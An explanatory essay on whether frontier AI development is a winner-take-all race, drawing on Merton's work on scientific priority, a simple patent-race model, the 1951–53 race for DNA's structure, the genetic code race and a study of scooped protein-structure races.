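# Is frontier AI a winner-take-all race? Lessons from DNA and other scientific races

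## What a winner-take-all race is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Executives and politicians often describe this work as a race, either between the companies or between the two countries. Some add that the race is winner-take-all, which means that the first to finish, in this case by reaching very advanced AI, gets nearly everything, however small the margin.

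Whether frontier AI is a winner-take-all race affects how much a sensible competitor should hurry. If the first finisher gets everything, a lab that spends three extra months testing a model might lose the entire prize to a rival that skipped the tests. If the runner-up's prize (what the second finisher gets, as a share of what the first gets) is 80 or 90 percent, a lab that comes second because of the same delay loses much less.

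Investors seem to lean towards the first view. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks the labs' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect from companies trying to take most of a market. He doubts that they will succeed or that the race has a finish line, and he expects them to keep racing.

### Three prizes

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "winning", which mixes up three prizes.

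Credit in science takes the form of priority, the recognition that goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. It can go almost entirely to one person even when everyone else is free to use the discovery as soon as it is published.

Another is exclusive control of a product or a market, through a patent, a secret or customers who find it hard to leave. Being early sometimes helps a company get that control. *Winner take all science* (Dynomight, 2023) gives the example of medicines. Once the first approved drug for a condition becomes the standard of care, every later drug has to be tested against it, which makes the later trials harder and more expensive. Economists call this a first-mover advantage, a benefit that comes from being early and that later entrants cannot get by doing equally good work. Still, a latecomer with a better social network can take the market from the pioneer. In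 science, by contrast, a team that rushes out a poor write-up of a discovery usually keeps priority, and most of the credit, even if another team publishes a far clearer account some months later.

Another prize is power over rivals, such as the ability to spy on them, coerce them or block their attacks. A state can win it in secret, without getting credit or having anything to sell, and a short lead may be enough if the state uses it before rivals catch up.

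In Furman's account of AI, the three don't always go together. With social networks, people had to join the one their friends used, so a single firm could take most of the market. Nobody has to use OpenAI's ChatGPT because a friend does; Anthropic's Claude works just as well for someone who prefers it, and switching has so far been fairly easy. Furman compares better models to faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour is irrelevant to most drivers. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best "just may not work". On this view, AI could be close to winner-take-all in those fields but not at all in office work. The comparison assumes that a better model doesn't help build the next one, which is very much in dispute.

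An argument about one prize therefore gives little support to claims about the others. Google's dominance of search is evidence about markets but poor evidence about military power, and the fame of James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA, is poor evidence about either.

### Priority and multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained in 1957 why being first matters so much in science. Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it without paying, and the author keeps only the recognition for having found it. Merton wrote that property rights in science become "whittled down to just this one", a passage the economist Carolyn Stein teaches in *The Economics of Science*. A team that reports the same result later adds nothing new, so in principle it gets no recognition. In practice, the losers of races to solve protein structures get nearly half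 of the citations that the two competing papers receive.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, blamed this reward system for secrecy early in a project, premature papers meant to stake a claim, and furious quarrels over who came first. Scientists tend to deny that they care about coming first. Sigmund Freud's biographer, for example, wrote that Freud was "never interested in questions of priority", but Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which he was interested.

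Scientists quarrel over priority because two or more of them sometimes make the same discovery independently. In 1961 Merton assembled 264 cases of this. As John Hedley Brooke summarises his argument, multiple discovery is the rule, and a discovery with a single finder needs explaining. Usually the explanation is that someone else was working towards it and was beaten to it. Scientists' concern for priority also supports the argument, since a scientist with no competitors would have no reason to hurry.

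In a famous case, Charles Darwin nearly lost priority for the theory of natural selection. He had delayed publishing it for about twenty years because he feared controversy and had geology to finish. On June 18, 1858, he received a letter from Alfred Wallace, who had arrived at essentially the same idea. Less than two weeks later, the Linnean Society heard a joint paper by the two men, and Darwin rushed out *On the Origin of Species* the following year.

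If near-ties are frequent, many winners get most of the credit for a discovery that somebody else would have made soon afterward, perhaps within a few weeks. Dynomight gives an example. Suppose a rival is certain to make a momentous discovery in a year, and a scientist who joins the race has an even chance of winning it by a week. The scientist could instead work on a problem that nobody else can solve and that seems one-tenth as important. Joining the race brings five times as much expected credit, half that of a momentous discovery rather than a tenth, but it gives the rest of the world only an even chance of having the discovery a week sooner.

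Lists of ties do not show how common ties are, because nobody compiles a matching list of discoveries with one finder. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said that it had already happened on their current project. Clancy infers a risk of around 2.5 percent per project. Formal disputes over who invented something first involved about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications. These rates are low. If an abandoned idea has a 3 percent chance each year that someone else will publish it, the odds are slightly better than even that nobody will have done so after twenty years.

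Ideas that are widely seen as important attract more researchers. Among protein structures, the most popular cluster of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If an important idea had a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, as Clancy supposes, only 12 percent of such ideas would not have been rediscovered after two decades. The 10 percent figure is illustrative, but the claim that important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered is well supported.

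*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found signs of the same crowding. Merton had modelled the number of finders per discovery with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that finders arrive independently and that very few discoveries have many finders. Li and colleagues compared this model with four datasets, including Merton's own 264 cases. In every one, a few discoveries had far more finders than the model predicts. They also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their evidence for that is weaker because their citation dataset uses a loose test, counting two papers as the same discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper.

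Merton was more careful about calling discoveries inevitable than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that nobody knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, and a funder who cuts the "duplication" down to one team may not get the discovery at all. A discovery also has to be noticed. Patrick Matthew published a version of natural selection in 1831 to very little effect, so Dynomight guesses that Darwin sped up the theory quite a bit, even though Wallace's letter showed that he had reached the same idea independently.

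Several well-funded teams are pursuing very advanced AI, which is about as visible a prize as there has ever been. Merton's argument should therefore apply almost fully. If the leading lab vanished tomorrow, another would probably reach the same point before long. But the argument doesn't show what the leading lab could do before others catch up.

### The simplest model of a race

Glenn Loury, in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), gave economists their basic model of a patent race. Research in this model is a lottery that never stops drawing. Each team pays for research that gives it a success rate *h*, so that its chance of succeeding in any short stretch of time is *h* multiplied by the length of that stretch. The first team to succeed collects a prize *V*. Everyone else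 gets nothing. If *H* is the sum of all the teams' rates, then:

- a team working alone needs 1/*h* years on average;
- a team's chance of finishing first is *h*/*H*;
- the first success, by whichever team, arrives after 1/*H* years on average.

Two teams with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 a year would need 1 year and 1.25 years on average if each worked alone. If they race, the slower team has a 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, chance of finishing first, and the first success arrives after 1/1.8 years on average, a little under seven months. When the slower team loses, it finishes an average of 1.25 years after the winner. In about 7 percent of all races between these teams, less than a month separates them, and the loser still gets nothing, just as it would if it were three years behind.

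If the slower team spends more and raises its rate to 1.0, its chance of winning goes from 44 to 50 percent, a gain worth 5.6 percent of *V*. That gain comes from its rival, while everyone else benefits because the first success arrives about 20 days sooner. Loury showed that, as a result, each firm spends more than is best for society and free entry brings in too many firms, even when the prize equals the invention's full value to society.

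A substantial prize for second place removes most of the incentive to race harder. If second place is worth 80 percent of *V*, moving up to first adds only 20 percent of *V*, and the same extra effort gains the slower team about 1.1 percent of *V* instead of 5.6 percent.

The model's weak point is that a team's chance of success does not grow with the work it has already done. A team three years into the project has the same chance of finishing next month as it had in its first month. The model therefore cannot represent one team being ahead, or a team that is behind catching up or quitting.

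This leaves out a lot, as splitting the job into two steps shows. If two equally good teams must each complete two steps, the odds start out even. Once one team has completed its first step and the other hasn't, the leader wins three times out of four. The follower may decide that a one-in-four chance does not cover its costs and drop out, which settles the race long before the finish. Or it may read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff and complete its first step at very little expense, which makes the odds even again. Knowledge that reaches rivals through publication, hiring, imitation or theft is called spillover. Furman expects plenty of it between the United States and China, in both directions.

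Theory alone cannot settle which of these happens. It depends on the particular race, and four questions about past races help to find out:

1. **What did first place win?** The answer may be credit, control of a market, power over rivals, or some mixture of them.
2. **What did second place win?** A race was winner-take-all only if the runner-up came away with next to nothing, and the answer can differ from one prize to another.
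3. **How long did the lead last?** Lead time is how long the nearest rival takes to match what the leader has done. Two months of sole possession and ten years of it are very different prizes, even if the leader holds everything in the meantime.
4. **What ended the lead, or preserved it?** Patents, secrecy, high costs and the habits of customers can all keep rivals out, while spillover lets them in. An old race is a guide to AI only as far as the same mechanism works on AI models.

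## The structure of DNA, 1951 to 1953

DNA carries genes, but in 1950 few scientists believed that it did. Oswald Avery, a bacteriologist in New York, had reported in 1944 that DNA could pass an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Most biochemists still expected genes to consist of protein, because DNA has only four kinds of building block and looked too simple. As the molecular biologist Gunther Stent recounts in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), opinion turned in 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside. The race to find DNA's structure therefore had few entrants for most of its length: a group at King's College London, two men at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and, late in the race, the chemist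 Linus Pauling in California.

Chemists already knew that DNA has a backbone of alternating sugars and phosphates, and that each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. They also knew that the chain has a direction, because each phosphate attaches to different carbon atoms on the two sugars it joins. Nobody knew how many chains a DNA molecule had, whether they ran the same way, whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards, or what held the molecule together.

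Researchers could look for the structure of DNA in two ways. One was to fire X-rays at a DNA fibre and work backwards from the spots they left on film. The film recorded how strong each scattered wave was but not where its peaks fell, so nobody could calculate the structure directly from the picture. The other way was to build a scale model using bond lengths and angles that chemists had already measured, then check whether such a molecule would produce the observed spots. Pauling had used models to find the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins, narrowly beating the Cavendish to it in 1951.

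### King's takes the lead

In 1950 Maurice Wilkins, the deputy head of the King's laboratory, and his student Raymond Gosling took the best X-ray picture of DNA yet, using a very good sample from a Swiss chemist. Rosalind Franklin joined them in January 1951. She was a physical chemist who had spent several years in Paris studying coal and similar carbons with X-rays.

Franklin soon found that pictures of DNA had been confusing because earlier workers had mostly been photographing a mixture of two forms without knowing it. She used salt solutions to control the humidity around the fibre. At about 75 percent relative humidity the DNA was crystalline, which she called the A form. Above that it took up water, lengthened abruptly and changed into what she called the B form. Aaron Klug, who later worked with her on viruses, describes these experiments from her notebooks in *The Discovery of the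 DNA Double Helix*.

The A form gave many sharp spots in a complicated arrangement, while the B form gave a simpler pattern, a large X, which is characteristic of a helix. Measurements taken directly from the B picture show that the helix repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that smaller units, which turned out to be the stacked bases, follow one another every 3.4 ångströms, so there are ten units in each turn.

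In November 1951, Franklin gave a talk at King's on her results. She thought the A form of DNA was probably a bundle of two or three helical chains with the phosphates on the outside, where water could reach them. King's therefore had the best data and much of the right answer within a year of her arrival.

### Thirteen months without a rival

James Watson, a young American biologist who had just moved to Cambridge, was in the audience. By his own admission he took no notes, as Francis Crick's biographer Matthew Cobb pointed out in a 2016 essay. Watson told Crick, who was writing a PhD on the protein haemoglobin, what he remembered, and they built a model in a week. It had three chains, with the phosphates packed together in the middle and the bases pointing outwards. When the King's group came to see it, Franklin asked where the water was. Because Watson had misunderstood her figures, he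 and Crick replied that there wasn't any.

Sir Lawrence Bragg, the head of the Cavendish, then banned further work on DNA at Cambridge. He had agreed this with John Randall, who ran the King's laboratory, according to Paul Doty in *The DNA Story, Part III* (2004). Crick and Watson lent King's the jigs they had used to make their models, but nobody there used them.

The group with the best data now also had no rival in Britain, but it made little use of this advantage for thirteen months. Much of the trouble began with a letter Randall sent Franklin before she arrived, telling her that she and Gosling would do the X-ray work on DNA. He didn't warn her that Wilkins meant to continue his own work on it, and he didn't show the letter to Wilkins, who came back from holiday to find a newcomer in charge of his project and his student. In July 1951, after Wilkins spoke about DNA at a meeting in Cambridge,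 Franklin told him to stop working on it. They eventually divided the problem, with Franklin taking the A form and Wilkins the B form, and spent much of 1952 not speaking. Doty calls the management of the unit "a recipe for failure". According to Cobb's essay, the main reason Watson and Crick were able to win was that Franklin and Wilkins failed to work together.

Franklin also lost time by choosing to work on the A form. Its sharp spots could give a more precise answer, and Klug thinks the choice was reasonable at the time. But her method for working out the structure had never succeeded on a repeating unit nearly so large. Then, in the spring of 1952, one fibre happened to give a lopsided pattern, which suggested that the A form might not be a helix. Crick told her in a tea queue to ignore it as an accident, but she took it seriously and spent months trying to fit her measurements to rods,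 sheets and a figure of eight.

Doty writes that Franklin rejected a helix for the B form too. Franklin's notebook is better evidence, and it shows her using the theory of helical diffraction to analyse a B picture in May 1952. That month Gosling, working under her guidance, took the clearest B picture anyone had seen, now famous as Photograph 51. Franklin put it aside and went back to the A form.

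### Five weeks in Cambridge

In the last week of January 1953, a manuscript by Pauling arrived at the Cavendish. It proposed a structure for DNA, again with three chains and the phosphates in the middle. Pauling had also left the phosphates without their electric charge, which was a plain chemical mistake. Watson and Crick saw at once that the structure was impossible. According to the science museum Exploratorium's *Pauling*, they expected him to realize this within six weeks.

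Bragg had competed with Pauling since the early 1930s, when both studied minerals, and he called his team's defeat over the alpha helix the "greatest fiasco" of his scientific life. Watson argued that Pauling would try again, and the King's group seemed divided and stuck, so Bragg lifted the ban.

Pauling was probably less of a threat than he seemed from Cambridge. King's had refused to show him its pictures in 1952, so he was working from older and worse ones, and the State Department had denied him a passport for a meeting in London where he might have asked again. Klug doubts that even Pauling could have found the structure without data. Crick reported in *The double helix* (1974) that Pauling liked the correct structure immediately but needed a little time to decide that his own was wrong. Crick thought Pauling might never have decided this without seeing the correct one. Watson and Crick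 may therefore have had no need to hurry, but Bragg would hardly have let them start without the apparent threat from Pauling.

Two days before Bragg relented, Watson had taken a copy of Pauling's manuscript to King's, where Wilkins showed him the striking new picture of the B form. Watson came back excited, with a few measurements. He and Crick combined these with what they remembered of Franklin's arguments and arrived at a helix about 20 ångströms across, with ten units per turn and the backbones on the outside.

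#### The report and the direction of the chains

Watson began with two chains running the same way, which looked natural. To fit the estimated number of building blocks and repeat the pattern every 34 ångströms, each chain had to rise 68 ångströms per turn, and the two chains had to be offset by half a turn. This put successive sugars too close together, and the model was hard to build.

In the second week of February, Max Perutz, Crick's supervisor, gave the pair a report that King's had written for its funder, the Medical Research Council. Perutz sat on the committee that had inspected King's. The report contained Franklin's finding that crystals of the A form had a symmetry known as C2. Crick recognised it because the haemoglobin crystals in his own thesis had the same symmetry.

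C2 symmetry means that a half turn about a certain axis leaves the crystal looking the same. In DNA that axis lies across the fibre, so the half turn reverses the direction of every chain. The fibre can look the same afterwards only if it also contains chains running the opposite way. Crick concluded that the molecule had two chains running in opposite directions.

This also fixed the awkward shape. Each chain could now complete a turn in 34 ångströms instead of 68, so each unit twisted 36 degrees from the last instead of 18. Watson found the new chain easier to build. Klug calls the change "a critical step in getting the backbone structure right".

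Franklin had worked out the C2 symmetry in 1951 and described it in the talk Watson heard. Her training in Paris hadn't covered the formal crystallography she needed to see what the symmetry implied. She once told Klug she could have kicked herself for missing the implication.

#### The bases

The remaining problem was to fit the bases into the space between the backbones. Adenine and guanine have two rings of atoms and are larger than thymine and cytosine, which have one. Watson first tried pairing each base with another of the same kind, such as adenine with adenine, but this would have made some pairs much wider than others.

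Watson was also using the wrong shapes for the bases. Each base can exist in two forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms hold the pairs together, so the wrong form gives the wrong pairs. Jerry Donohue, an American chemist who happened to share the office, pointed out the mistake in the last week of February, and Watson cut new shapes out of cardboard. One morning, before Crick came in, he found that adenine fitted thymine and guanine fitted cytosine, and that the two pairs were almost identical in size and shape.

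This pairing of bases allowed any sequence to fit inside a regular backbone. It also explained the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA always contains as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine. Because each chain determined the sequence of the other, a cell could copy the molecule by separating the chains and building a new partner on each. On February 28, about five weeks after Pauling's manuscript arrived, Crick announced in a nearby pub that he and Watson had found the secret of life.

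Watson asked Wilkins to be a co-author, but Wilkins declined because he'd had no part in the last stage. The two laboratories agreed to publish separately, and on April 25 *Nature* carried three papers under one heading: Watson and Crick's model, then one from Wilkins and two colleagues, then one from Franklin and Gosling. Near the end of their paper, Watson and Crick wrote that it had "not escaped our notice" that the pairing suggests a way to copy the genetic material. Crick had wanted to discuss this at length, but Watson was against it because he periodically feared that the structure was wrong. They settled on one sentence, which Crick described in 1974 as "a claim to priority," because somebody else would otherwise have written in to make the point.

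### The dispute over Franklin's data

Watson probably didn't work out the structure just by glimpsing Photograph 51, despite the popular story that grew out of his 1968 memoir, *The Double Helix*. Franklin had had the picture for eight months and already knew that the B form was some kind of helix. Crick said he hadn't seen it before he and Watson built the model, and that Watson hadn't remembered enough detail to make the arguments Franklin made from it. The photograph certainly made Watson keener, but the report is stronger evidence that he and Crick depended on King's.

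Crick himself noted in 1974 that Franklin hadn't seen that her crystals implied chains running in opposite directions, "although we had deduced this from her own experimental data". Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin's contributions to solving the structure of DNA* (2023) shows that in his lecture notes he credited the report with the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit. In their full technical account of 1954, he and Watson wrote that without the King's data their structure "would have been most unlikely, if not impossible".

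Lynne Elkin, in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix* (2003), finds Watson and Crick's published acknowledgements far too weak. In their 1953 paper they said only that knowledge of the "general nature" of the King's results had stimulated them, which Elkin considers one of the greatest understatements in scientific writing. She points out that they hedged again in 1954, adding that King's had not shown them the details of its X-ray pictures and that the structure was "largely the result of extensive model building".

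That hedge is close to Cobb's position in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data* (2025). He concludes from interviews that Crick gave in the 1960s and a close reading of the papers that the breakthrough itself used none of Franklin's data. In his account, Watson and Crick spent a month fiddling with cardboard shapes and the rules of chemistry, found the structure almost by accident, and only then saw that it matched her measurements. But in 2016 Cobb had written that her data "were what Watson and Crick used to build their double helix structure". In 2023 he told Science News, for *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role in the discovery of DNA's double helix?*, that they had used numbers from the report as a kind of check on trial and error, and also that they "could not have done it" without the data from Franklin and Wilkins.

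Cobb's 2025 statement is largely right if the breakthrough was the pairing of the bases, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole structure. Watson found the pairs using cardboard and Donohue's advice, and Klug agrees that Watson made no explicit use of the symmetry. But the backbone into which the pairs had to fit came partly from work at King's, and even the pairing relied on that work a little. In an interview from around 1990, which the interviewer later posted at Why Evolution Is True, Crick recalled that when Watson showed him the pairs, he saw that they had the right symmetry because he already knew that the chains ran in opposite directions. He had learned this from the report.

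#### Did she know?

Whether Watson and Crick needed the data is a separate question from whether they took it behind Franklin's back. In 2023, Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort, who is writing Watson's biography, found new documents that bear on the second question. The most important is a January 1953 letter to Crick from Pauline Cowan, a student at King's, about a seminar that Franklin and Gosling were about to give. Cowan wrote that Crick might not want to bother coming, because the seminar was for a general audience and Perutz already knew all the results.

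Cobb and Comfort infer that Franklin knew the report would reach Watson and Crick and didn't mind. Their reading is reasonable, but the letter is weak evidence for it. Cowan was passing on what Franklin and Gosling had told her, and Franklin could have known that Perutz had a report without knowing that two men in his laboratory would build a model from it. In 2023 Cobb said that Franklin "almost invited" Crick to ask Perutz, and by 2025 he was writing that she "suggested" it.

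Franklin's later behaviour fits his view better than the view that she felt robbed. Two months after the papers came out, she explained a model to visitors at a Royal Society exhibition, where the summary named all seven authors. She became a close friend of Crick and his wife and stayed with them while she recovered from cancer surgery. Neither she nor Wilkins ever complained. Elkin's explanation is that Franklin probably never learned how much Watson and Crick had used. Elkin notes that in 1951 Franklin had been furious with an acquaintance who planned to publish one of her ideas without proper credit. Cobb and Comfort answer that Franklin had read the 1954 paper, in which Watson and Crick referred to a "preliminary report" from King's. But as Klug points out, the paper didn't mention that they had got the C2 symmetry from that report, so Franklin could have read it without learning about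 the step that mattered most.

Cobb and Comfort's larger claim is that Franklin was "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix", as quoted in the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023). They have good evidence that people at the time saw the discovery as joint work. For instance, a journalist at *Time* magazine drafted an article in 1953 that presented it that way and sent it to Franklin to check. Franklin also contributed at least as much of the evidence as anyone else. But "quartet" suggests that the four were working together, and in February 1953 they weren't. Franklin didn't know that Watson and Crick had started building models again, and they were unaware of how far she had got.

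### How far behind was she?

Franklin had made a lot of progress toward the structure. On January 19, she worked out from her analysis of the A form that it had two chains running in opposite directions, which Crick would infer from the C2 symmetry a few weeks later. She returned to the B form on February 10. On February 23 she was considering a single chain for it, but the next day she decided that both forms had two. By mid-March she had calculated the paths of the two backbones.

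In a draft dated March 17, one day before the Cambridge manuscript reached King's, Franklin described the B form of DNA as two helical chains with the phosphates outside and the bases inside. She hadn't yet realised that its chains, like those of the A form, ran in opposite directions. She also hadn't worked out how the bases paired, though she knew Chargaff's ratios and the correct shapes of at least three bases. Her notes show that she thought the two large bases were interchangeable, as were the two small ones. Klug considers the step from there to specific pairs a large one but has little doubt that she was about to take it.

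Crick thought Franklin was two steps from the solution. Klug, who discussed the question with him several times, thought she was one and a half or two steps away. They agreed that she would have solved the structure, but gradually, publishing the results in a series of papers.

That assumes she would have kept going. In mid-March she left for Birkbeck College, across London, to work on viruses, and Elkin reports that Randall made her promise not to experiment on DNA there or even think about it. Wilkins may have been the most likely to finish the work. He had just told Cambridge that he was going to work full time on DNA, and he meant to try building models.

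The models would have helped. Agnes Bolinska, in *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination* (2018), treats the problem as a search in which every fact rules out some of the possible structures. It's best to start with facts that rule out many structures and are rarely wrong, such as bond lengths and angles. X-ray pictures also rule out many structures, but they need interpretation, and a mistake can rule out the right one. Bragg's team made that kind of mistake in 1950, when they rejected a structure close to the alpha helix because it didn't account for a particular spot in the X-ray pictures. Franklin lost months in much the same way because of her lopsided fibre.

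Other researchers might have joined the race. A researcher at Leeds had taken a clear helical picture in 1951, almost a year before Photograph 51, and the Nottingham chemist Michael Creeth had drawn a two-chain model in 1948, according to *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA and a re-evaluation of the 1948 Creeth two-chain model for its structure*. Neither group was still pursuing the structure by 1953.

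Crick guessed in 1974 that without him and Watson, someone else would have found the structure within two or three years. If Franklin had stayed on the problem, the delay might have been only months. Several people were converging on the discovery, as Merton would have expected.

#### Would it have been the same discovery?

Erwin Chargaff, who thought he had received too little credit for his ratios, wrote in a review of Watson's memoir that without Shakespeare there would be no *Timon of Athens*, but that in science "What A does today, B or C or D could surely do tomorrow."

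Stent thought this unfair to scientists. He knew most of the people involved, and he agreed that somebody else would have found the structure. But he expected it to emerge gradually, over months or years, from the work of several people. One would notice that DNA is a double helix, another would find the hydrogen bonds between the chains, a third would propose that large bases pair with small ones, and a fourth would identify the specific pairs. The explanation of how the molecule copies itself might have to wait for yet another scientist. Meanwhile, others would confuse everyone by proposing wrong structures. Watson and Crick contributed the whole solution at once, and Stent thought that made the achievement as much their own as a play is its author's.

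Crick was flattered but "not completely convinced". He preferred to say the structure had made Watson and Crick, since he had been almost unknown at the time and most people thought Watson too bright to be sound. He thought the molecule was beautiful enough to make an impression however its structure was revealed. He pointed out that the genetic code had plenty of impact even though scientists worked it out in pieces over several years. He also doubted it made much difference that Columbus was the one who discovered America. He thought it mattered more that people and money were available to exploit the discovery.

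Bernard Dixon, an early critic, argued in *The creative element* (1973) that Stent had confused the content of a discovery with the way somebody makes it. The way may be personal, but the result describes something that already existed, which is why nobody reads Newton to learn astronomy. Stent partly concedes this in his own article, where he says that one short sentence about a double-stranded, self-complementary helix now conveys the essence of the 1953 paper, whereas no summary can replace *Timon*.

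Stent seems right about the timetable, since Klug and Crick also expected Franklin's version to come out in stages. If six people had published the structure in six instalments, no single winner would have taken the credit. Watson and Crick got so much of the credit partly because they finished the last few steps together, before anyone else had published the earlier ones.

### What the winners got

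Watson and Crick became famous, though not at once. Biochemists were doubtful at first, and Wilkins's group spent about seven years testing the model against better X-ray pictures. Crick, Watson and Wilkins won the 1962 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Franklin had died in 1958, at 37, so the committee did not have to choose three of the four. Neither Watson nor Crick mentioned her in his Nobel lecture.

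Even the credit was therefore not quite winner-take-all. Wilkins shared the Nobel Prize although he belonged to the losing laboratory and had turned down a place on the winning paper. Other contributors received much less credit. Donohue, whom Watson and Crick thanked in one sentence of their 1953 paper, later complained that without him they would "still be puttering around" pairing each base with its own kind.

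Watson and Crick's lead in knowledge was very short. Their manuscript reached King's less than three weeks after the day in the pub, and the structure reached everyone else exactly eight weeks after that day. They ended the lead themselves by publishing, because that was the only way to get credit. At a big meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that summer, the organisers gave every participant copies of the three papers.

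After that, Watson and Crick had no control over what anyone did with the structure. The National Library of Medicine's *The Discovery of the Double Helix, 1951-1953* traces a multibillion-dollar biotechnology industry back to the discovery. Klug thinks the link is less direct, because the industry depended on later tools that other people invented for reading, cutting and copying DNA. On either account, coming first in 1953 gave Watson and Crick no claim on the proceeds.

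#### The genetic code

The discovery opened a new race almost immediately. In a second paper, on May 30, 1953, Watson and Crick suggested that the sequence of bases is a code. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and the new race was to find out which bases stand for which amino acid. If finding the structure first had given anyone a lasting advantage, it should have helped them in this race. Crick thought about the problem for the next ten or twelve years. He and Watson belonged to the RNA Tie Club, an exclusive group that the physicist George Gamow formed to work on it.

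Marshall Nirenberg, a little-known scientist at the National Institutes of Health near Washington, and Heinrich Matthaei, who worked with him, deciphered the first word of the genetic code before any of the club's members, according to the Office of NIH History. They used the contents of broken-up cells, which can still make protein in a test tube when they receive RNA, the molecule that carries DNA's instructions. Matthaei set up twenty tubes, one for each amino acid, and used radioactive labels to see which amino acid ended up in protein. To each tube he added an artificial RNA made only of the base uracil. The phenylalanine tube showed unusual activity at three in the morning on May 27, 1961, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. This meant that a run of uracils coded for phenylalanine.

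Only 35 people came to Nirenberg's talk about the result in Moscow that August. Crick heard about it and arranged for him to give the talk again, to about a thousand people.

Nirenberg was now in the lead, but Severo Ochoa of New York University, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1959 and had far more money, took up the same method and began working through the other words. For example, Nirenberg couldn't get an RNA made only of adenine to produce anything, but Ochoa's group used a different procedure and showed that it coded for lysine. The National Library of Medicine's *Translating the Code of Life and the Nobel Prize, 1962-1968* describes how Nirenberg responded with a team of about twenty, some of them from other laboratories at the National Institutes of Health. In 1964 and 1965 his colleague Philip Leder developed a filtering machine that helped them find the order of the bases within each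 word, which the earlier experiments couldn't show. Ochoa had stopped by then. In 1966, five years after the first word, Nirenberg announced that he had deciphered all sixty-four.

Nirenberg shared the 1968 Nobel Prize with Robert Holley and Har Gobind Khorana, who had worked on other parts of the problem. Matthaei, who had run the 1961 experiment, was not included.

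## Races to solve protein structures and the cost of second place

Historians tend to write about races for major discoveries, especially when the loser has a grievance. They rarely write about a team that comes second with a routine result, publishes it in a lesser journal and moves on. Famous cases like the double helix may therefore make second place look worse than it usually is. To measure its usual effect, researchers need to collect many ordinary races and track what happens to the losers.

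In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) estimated the rewards for being first in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, mostly from X-ray pictures of crystals. A project can take years. Labs are secretive because a finished structure is easy to copy, and most labs that lose a race discover late in the project that they had a rival.

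### Finding the races

Journals require authors to deposit a structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing it. The archive keeps each deposit secret, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway.

Every project therefore has a deposit date and a release date. Hill and Stein define team A as scooping team B if A's structure is released after B deposits its own but before B's is released, so B finished without seeing A's structure and would probably have come first if A hadn't existed. Because of the one-year rule, losers who gave up on publishing still appear in the data. Hill and Stein counted two teams as solving the same protein if the amino-acid sequences matched by at least 50 percent in the archive's comparisons. They found 1,611 races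 between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. But Irvine deposited its structure on March 27, 2013, a week before Leiden did, and the archive released it in June, two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

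The order of finish in these races is close to random, because both teams have completed the work and much depends on how quickly editors and reviewers respond. Winners were somewhat more likely than losers to come from one of the world's top 50 universities (28 percent against 22) and less likely to come from Asia (16 percent against 22). But their structures were almost equally good, and the citations Hill and Stein predicted from each team's record and university were only about 6 percent higher for winners. Adjusting for such differences lowers the estimated citation penalty for finishing second from 24.5 percent to 20.8 percent.

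### What the losers lost

About 88 percent of winning projects led to a published paper, and losing a race lowered that chance by 2.6 percentage points. Losing also lowered the chance of publishing in one of the field's top ten journals from 32 percent to about 26 percent. Over five years, losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations than winners.

If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, so the winner has 56 percent of their combined citations and the loser has 44 percent. Measured in citations, the loser's prize is 79 percent of the winner's, which is close to the 80 percent at which the slower team in the simple patent race had little to gain from racing harder.

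Most of the citation gap comes from editors' decisions about which papers to publish. When both papers reached ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer after adjusting for the journal. Top journals seem to reject papers that are no longer new. Some scooped papers did get into journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90 percent of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out. A few journals have tried to reduce this penalty, including *PLOS Biology*, which argues that "summiting Everest second is still an incredible achievement" and now considers scooped papers.

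The penalty also grows with the delay. Losers who followed within a month had no fewer citations than the winners, while those eight months behind had about half as many. In a winner-take-all race, the length of the delay would hardly matter. The figures for long delays may exaggerate the effect of lateness, though, because weak projects may also be slower to publish.

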